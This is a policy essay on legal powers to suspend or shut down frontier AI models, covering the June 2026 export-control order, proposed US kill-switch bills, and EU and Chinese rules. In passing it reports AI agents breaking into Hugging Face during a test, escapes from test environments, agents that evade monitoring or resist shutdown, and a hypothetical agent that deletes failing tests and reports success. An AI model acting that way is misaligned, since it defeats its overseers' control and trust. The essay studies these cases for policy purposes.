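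Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but David Sacks gave one publicly. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic disputed this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which people who defend networks do every day. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, no company could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

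Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its account has some outside support. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic also tested other models on the most serious finding, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials disclosed no specific finding of their own, so outsiders can't tell how strong the government's case was.

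The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their tests.

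OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to wait. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman discussed the company's next model, GPT-5.6, with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Altman told employees it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening, but fear of an order may not fully explain its decision, because it had been showing officials the model since before Anthropic's trouble began.

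### How far the order reached

The June order is the best evidence so far that a government can cut off users' access to a commercial AI model within hours. It worked quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models and chose to obey. If Anthropic had published the models' weights (their trained parameters), Lutnick could not have recalled them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, and that software has none. This is right about open-weight models, but not about models that people can reach only through the developer's systems.

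The worldwide effect was partly an accident. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Fable would have stayed available to Americans. Companies now have a reason to build such checks, which would let them obey a similar order while still serving domestic customers.

The order did not stop training. Anthropic's American employees could keep using Mythos 5 inside the company and working on its successor, though they would have worked more slowly without their foreign colleagues. Rozenshtein points out that the order might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. If the danger were recursive self-improvement inside a company, an order like this one would take the model away from customers but let most of the dangerous work continue.

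### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that public rules have often followed. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

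Anthropic's customers first heard only that the government had cited "national security authorities". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the legal grounds became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick had relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, accept that the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using it against every foreign national in the world.

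The weakest part of the government's case is its claim that using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, an answer crosses the border but the weights stay on the provider's machines. The Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of access, presumably because its members thought existing law didn't already cover it.

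The rules for foreign nationals inside the United States raise a similar problem. Releasing controlled technology to them counts as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology under this rule, but a foreign customer who only reads the model's answers probably doesn't.

The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can train its own system on the model's answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. But the same regulations let companies release a program's object code, the form a computer runs, to foreign nationals in the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some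 answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would better support an order about particular answers than Lutnick's letter, which covered the models as a whole.

No court has decided any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Companies usually challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that act's provisions on rule-making and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution,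 but such claims are usually harder to win.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) might cover remote use of a model better than export-control law does. A president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The process can take as little as a day. The Treasury usually enforces the orders, and it already restricts some cloud services to Russia.

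Whether a president could use IEEPA to withdraw an American company's frontier model is open to argument. If a company in Texas trains a model for American customers, there is no obvious foreign transaction to block. A president could point to the company's foreign investors or to the danger of foreign spies, but a court might ask why that justified stopping the company's own work. Congress has also barred presidents from using the act to regulate "informational materials", a limit known as the Berman Amendment. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Fable's answers are arguably informational materials too, which is one reason the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls. An emergency Trump declared in 2019 concerns foreign technology coming into the United States,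 so it is a poor fit for a model made by an American company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make industry produce what the country needs for its defence. A president can order a company to put government contracts ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Government lawyers could argue that this includes assigning a data centre to defence work, which would push out a training run already using it. The company might move the run elsewhere, and a judge might see the order as a disguised ban. Opponents would certainly cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision, which rejected President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

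The act has been more useful for finding out about training than for stopping it. Biden's October 2023 order used the act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the requirement ended when Trump rescinded the order. A new president could revive it quickly, and officials need to know about a training run before they can stop it. But most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so government lawyers would first have to check that they were still in force.

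### Promises that officials cannot enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's technical centre test their models, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar arrangements. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, attributes the government's leverage over GPT-5.6 to these agreements. Testers who find something alarming can warn the company and other officials, but they can't block the release. A company that ignores them breaks no law, so a court would have nothing to enforce.

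Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which includes a clause against compulsory licensing, does not change that. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, finds only one firm enforcement provision in the order, an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would normally act after the damage was done, and they would target the users.

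In practice, officials have treated the order as more binding than its text, which asks only for voluntary cooperation. Some of them told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned in July whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An administration official had already told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. This approach lets officials act quickly, but a company can't know in advance what standard it has to meet. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

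Mayer Brown's lawyers describe a more orderly way to use the same law. The Commerce Department could publish a temporary export classification that sets out the technical features of a dangerous model and applies to every developer. The department would still have to show that it has authority over remote access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is no more binding. It gives nobody the authority to order a shutdown. Its auditors may find evidence that an official needs, and it calls for a board committee to oversee the work. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk Trump's anger, although a regulator might argue that the company had deceived its customers.

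### Lawsuits and injunctions

Judges can order a company to stop doing something, within hours or days in an emergency. To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff in a federal court usually has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order is fair and in the public interest. It also has to show an injury of its own that has happened or is imminent. A campaigner who fears that AI will kill everyone would probably fail this test, because judges rarely accept a danger that everyone shares equally and that depends on a disputed forecast.

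State attorneys general are better placed, because consumer-protection laws let many of them sue on behalf of the public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Filing a suit does not stop a model, and if the state wins, the judge will normally order a remedy that addresses the specific violation. For example, an order to change a product's safeguards would leave OpenAI free to train its next model.

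Regulators have sometimes required more than a change of safeguards. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. The case is a precedent for making a company destroy a model, though it was a settlement over misuse of data and took far longer than an emergency would allow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful for getting evidence to officials than for stopping an AI system. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). The state can seek fines from a developer that breaks the law, but SB 53 does not let officials order a shutdown.

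### The European Union

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to make a developer withdraw a frontier model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, which lets it demand documents and test a model itself. If the tests give it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

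These powers are probably slower to use than Lutnick's letter, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the developer's side. Developers that follow the Act's voluntary code of practice must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Commission might therefore at least learn of an emergency quickly. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend the decision.

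The Act mostly does not cover research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market. An American company could obey a withdrawal order by leaving Europe and keep training at home. The Act also requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or something similar. That rule covers particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

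European regulators had already used an older law to take an AI service offline. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes the authority wanted. As with Fable, the regulator used a law that did not address catastrophic risk, and the order worked because the company complied.

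### China

Chinese regulators can block a public release, because rules from August 2023 require a company to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before launch. They can also order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The rules do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they give regulators little power to stop a dangerous training run.

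To pass, a service must uphold "core socialist values", but Zhang and colleagues find that requirements to prepare for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. Since February 2025, China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend constantly monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. They are advisory for providers, though a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore them.

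In an emergency, the Chinese leadership would probably rely more on its general authority over companies than on any of these rules. A company can ask a Chinese court to review an administrative penalty, but few would fight the central government over national security. China's leaders could therefore act quickly if they were convinced of the danger, even where the country's AI regulations don't cover the situation.

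The table covers what each power had been used for by December 2026.

| Power | Who acts, and how fast | What it cannot easily reach | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, within hours | Work by American staff; published weights | Withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, on an untested theory |
| IEEPA | President, within days | Domestic work; informational materials | Legal argument for withdrawing an American model |
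| Defense Production Act | President, within days | Research that no defence order displaces | Reporting of training runs from 2023 to 2025; stopping one is legal argument |
| Testing agreements, Order 14409 and the Accord | Developers, if they agree | A developer that refuses | The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks |
| US lawsuits | Courts, from hours to years | Danger without a broken law or a suitable plaintiff | Deletion of models by settlement; California's suit against OpenAI |
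| EU AI Act | European Commission, probably weeks or months | Training before release; markets outside Europe | New power since August 2026 |
| Chinese filing rules | Regulators, before release | Models without a public service | Routine condition of release |

### How rarely anyone stops a harmful system

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" leaves out most of the difficulty, because stopping a system requires the technical ability to interrupt it, the authority to do so, and agreement on what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. In June 2026 Anthropic had the technical ability and Lutnick claimed the authority, but the two sides never publicly agreed on the evidence. The government acted on a warning from Amazon and gave little weight to Anthropic's view of its own model.

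He compares four kinds of stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press, but in February 2026 passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing it. The man died ten days later. In a chemical plant, operators have to shut down equipment in the right order, and on a railway, stopping one train affects others. AI agents are harder still to stop, because several companies may control different parts of the system, the activity may continue elsewhere after one of them intervenes, and a capable agent may try to get round the stop.

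Perez examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, starting with about 1,400 recorded incidents. Two language models from different laboratories classified them independently, under a procedure he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for the analysis. He found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of these. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

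An official cannot use the 80 per cent figure to estimate how likely a government is to stop a dangerous frontier model, because most AI incidents are ordinary failures far from catastrophe. In some incidents a stop could not have helped, for instance because the harm was over before anyone knew of it. A record may also leave out a quiet shutdown, and the two language models could have made the same mistakes. The split between legal and technical causes is more useful. If it holds for frontier agents, a government that gives itself new legal powers will still fail to stop one unless somebody can find and shut down every running copy.

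Perez then examined 40 AI laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they should preserve or when the system could run again.

The last omission mattered in June, when Anthropic had no published standard for getting its models back. Lutnick had told the company by letter how to apply for a licence, but it negotiated the conditions with the government. These included a new classifier for a jailbreak that Anthropic still considered minor.

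## Emergency powers now proposed in the United States

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would require any federal order stopping a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk to state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic had no such conditions to work from in June. The bill is one of eight proposals for stopping or holding back dangerous models, which came from members of Congress, the state of California and the AI companies. None was law in early December 2026.

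### Where the proposals stood

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

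The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that would let states keep stricter laws of their own, but a week later there was still no revised text. Also on 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They were still asking experts for advice on the wording.

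The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that both versions are in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

California Governor Newsom's administration published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations, which include giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to turn these into law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

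Anthropic also drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress, and the draft leaked in October. On 30 November the company's chief executive set out a much stronger plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A few hours later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people.

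| Proposal | Trigger | Who holds the power | Evidence | Review | When the system may run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Homeland Security | The Secretary's determination | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; the order stands meanwhile | No expiry date or conditions |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Hearing at Commerce; a court only after a final order | On meeting stated conditions, or after 45 or 90 days without renewal |
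| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Bill text to come | Due process promised | Bill text to come |
| California report | An emergency | The state | For the legislature to define | Courts; the order stands meanwhile | For the legislature to define |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Enough to persuade the judge | A judge decides first | Presumably when the judge allows it |
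| Amodei's essay | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | A regulator | Tests and audits | "Clear procedures", not yet specified | When the model meets the standard |
| OpenAI's statement | A capability threshold | Nobody named | Perplexity and other tests | None proposed | When the developer shows adequate safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law's entry into force | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | None about a particular model | Ordinary court challenges | When the department has its staff and rules; never for superintelligence |

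### Harm that has happened and harm that might

The two July bills differ most in what must happen before an official can act. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. An incident counts if an AI system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also counts if a system sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides its activity from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

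Some of these incidents need not harm anyone. Suppose a programming agent deletes the tests its code keeps failing and reports success. It has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so the Secretary could issue an order. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over one deleted file, but the Secretary would still have a great deal of discretion. But officials with excellent evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster could not use the power until one of the listed incidents had happened.

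Commerce could act earlier under the FRONTIER Act, because it would only have to find a risk. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also come from a model that helps to make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A government lawyer could argue that the risk has to exist now but the deaths can come later. A company's lawyer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless.

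The bills also cover different companies and activities. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lets Commerce suspend training and internal use as well as public release. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Its listed actions mostly concern running a system and giving people access to it. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a company's newest and most capable model, because a new model would have no revenue from the previous year. Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then annually.

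### Would they have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu gives the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass his bill, and begins *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) with it. But his bill appears not to cover the attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would probably not trigger the emergency power. The bill also covers only systems offered to others, and one of the models was unreleased.

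Homeland Security could counter that the agents were outside the test from the moment they broke into another company. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the department could not settle the matter by regulation, because the bill lets it update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology but not of a covered incident. Lieu could fix this by amending the red-teaming exclusion so that it ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

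The FRONTIER Act would clearly have applied to OpenAI's internal testing, and the company would probably have had to report a loss of control. Whether Commerce could have issued an order is less clear, because the attack killed nobody. Officials could have argued that agents capable of breaking into Hugging Face might next break into a hospital or a water company. OpenAI could have answered that it had turned off its usual safeguards and would turn them back on. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that its side of this argument was right.

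Under Amodei's principles, regulators could have stopped internal use if they had judged the risk unacceptable. The California report, written after dozens of escapes from test environments, calls for independent testing at every stage of development, so it is presumably meant to cover such cases. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have applied earliest. If it had been in force in May, it would have forbidden the training run in which OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages.

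None of the shutdown powers would have stopped the attack while it was happening, because not even OpenAI knew about it. An order would have been most useful afterwards, to keep OpenAI from restarting similar tests until someone outside the company had checked the repairs.

### How high should the threshold be?

The June order against Anthropic, for which officials published no evidence, is a good argument for a high threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more regulation of AI, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. A vague emergency power would make this easier. A president could use it against a company whose executives had criticised him, or suspend one company's model while leaving a rival's equally capable model on sale. If the law required a risk of mass casualties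 and written reasons, a court could check whether an order met that standard.

The objection is that officials may be unable to prove such a risk until people have died. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the strongest parts of the FRONTIER Act apply only to catastrophic risk, while a developer only has to report a model's escape. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's draft by lawyers at Baker Botts, notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused deaths or damage on the scale of the draft's threshold. The draft doesn't require harm to have occurred, but a judge would want to know why the next incident should be so much worse than any before it.

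The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk without stating how probable it must be. Suppose testers think a model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That averages to 100 deaths, twice the number in the bill. But the developer could truthfully tell a court that the attack would probably never happen. Congress could avoid much of this argument by stating that a small chance of a very large disaster meets the requirement.

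A law could also require more evidence for longer suspensions. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order of up to 45 days, while a longer order requires a full written finding. But both orders depend on the same catastrophic threshold. A better law might let officials suspend a model for a few weeks after an escape or an attempt to disable monitoring, and require evidence of catastrophic risk to keep it suspended. Under the California report's recommendations, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that deals with the danger, which would make a lower threshold less worrying.

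Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this approach will fail, because nobody knows how to tell reliably which models will be dangerous. According to Common Dreams (2026), they fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, raising or lowering the threshold won't help much, and only a measure that stops all sufficiently advanced development will work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do that, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work, since its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

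### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The president can fire the cabinet secretaries who would hold these powers. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce must consult but can overrule. Under both bills, the relevant secretary "may" issue an order, so neither would force a sceptical administration to act. As long as Trump regards the danger as a hoax, his cabinet might not use the new powers.

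The FRONTIER Act would at least make a warning harder to ignore. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent evaluators with access to their internal records. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft has the same deadline. The Kill Switch Act relies on the company to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is too slow for an emergency.

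A company that received an order under Lieu's bill could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer in that time, the petition would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, which a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might be willing to pay. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million per violation per day is lower, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

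The FRONTIER Act would strictly limit court review of provisional orders. A company could demand a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to present the evidence and justify the order to a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. Unless the company made a constitutional claim, no court could review the order until Commerce issued a final one. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks in June, so under this bill a similar suspension could begin and end without any judge considering the evidence.

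In return, the bill's exclusivity clause would bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if such risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. Officials could try to give a different reason, such as keeping the technology from China's military.

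Anthropic's draft protects developers much more, because Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before stopping anything and no other agency could suspend a model. A judge can act within hours when a case is clear, but a case about AI risk would be clear only if the evidence were easy to explain. The most important evidence might be classified or consist of thousands of pages of agents' reasoning.

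### When a model may run again

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on lifting an order. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the risk has gone, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. An order also covers altered versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by slightly changing and renaming the model.

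The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need, but orders under the Act have no expiry date. A company could wait indefinitely for a decision from officials who would have nothing to gain by approving a model that might fail again.

According to The Standard, the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During that time nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy one that had not been released. A president might refuse to fill the department's posts out of dislike for it, which would prolong the pause, or rush to fill them with people who also disliked the pause. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, so researchers would need to know exactly when the pause had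 ended.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Shutdown powers deal with one model at a time, but Amodei also wants to slow how quickly each model helps build the next. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

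Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A regulator could extend the wait. Human researchers would have time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

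Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. That would prevent a runaway process lasting a few days but still permit very fast progress. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A company might also avoid the wait by training models in small steps, none of which counted as a large improvement. The regulator's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than its initial length.

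Anthropic is already trying a weaker version, in which it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. It has also postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. Amodei attributes the delay of at least six weeks to the need for better security and alignment, and denies that an incident caused it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

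Unlike most of the proposals, the delay has happened, but Anthropic chose its length and will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough. The delay shows that a leading company can withstand a six-week wait, which is useful to an official who has heard that any delay would be ruinous. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

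OpenAI's proposal is also staged. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with proof that people could still monitor what a model was doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. A regulator would also have to determine what level of perplexity indicated a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack. OpenAI doesn't propose a regulator, or any penalty for a company that passes a threshold without safeguards.

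Critics doubt that Anthropic will support the law Amodei describes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted compulsory testing for several serious risks. By October, Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting the much narrower draft. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, called the November essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make getting his principles passed into law a top priority. Members of Congress could test that promise by writing the principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to endorse it.

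### The votes

Lieu thinks Congress can pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Republicans control both chambers until January, so he would need their leaders to schedule a vote. Time would also be short, because if Congress adjourns within ten days of sending Trump the bill, not counting Sundays, Trump can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him.

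Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win enough Republican senators in the new Congress to overcome a filibuster, since Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have been among the leaders of the push to act. He is less hopeful about overriding a veto, which would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, because he expects that a bill able to attract that many votes today would be too weak to be of much use.

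Supporters of these bills could split over whether to override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers. A California shutdown power might survive, but the state would lose much of the information it needed to use that power. Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, and Trahan's November revision would make those standards a minimum that states could exceed. That should please Democrats, but the bill could lose the support of Obernolte and other Republicans who want a single national rule.

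A president could still veto AI measures attached to the annual defence bill or a funding bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day. But a veto would put soldiers' pay or the running of the government at risk, which gives both sides a reason to bargain. Wiblin suggests starting with proper funding for CAISI. Money for testers would be easier to negotiate than a shutdown power, and an official with that power would need the testers anyway.

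He also sees signs of very large majorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches. For anyone who expects a catastrophe within two years, a modest law that passes in early 2027 may do more good than a strong one that Trump vetoes, as long as it doesn't remove powers the government already has.

### Writing the law before the crisis

The best chance of passing a strong law may come just after another shocking incident. Wiblin guesses that politicians could then be 10 or 100 times more willing to act than they are now. The debate would also be less informed, because many politicians who had never worked on AI would join it, and voters might want the companies punished. He expects the popular demand to be a ban on superintelligence. Drafters would still have to turn that demand into definitions, deadlines and rights of appeal, and they would do this much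 better if they had months rather than a weekend.

Legislators who have not prepared a bill before a crisis will have to use whatever text is available. After an attack on a power grid, a frightened Congress might pass a complete, professionally drafted bill without noticing that it allowed only the Commerce Department to act, and only with a judge's prior permission. If only the companies have prepared a text, their preferences will probably become law. Legislators who oppose emergency powers also have a reason to prepare, since expiry dates and court review are easy to leave out in a panic.

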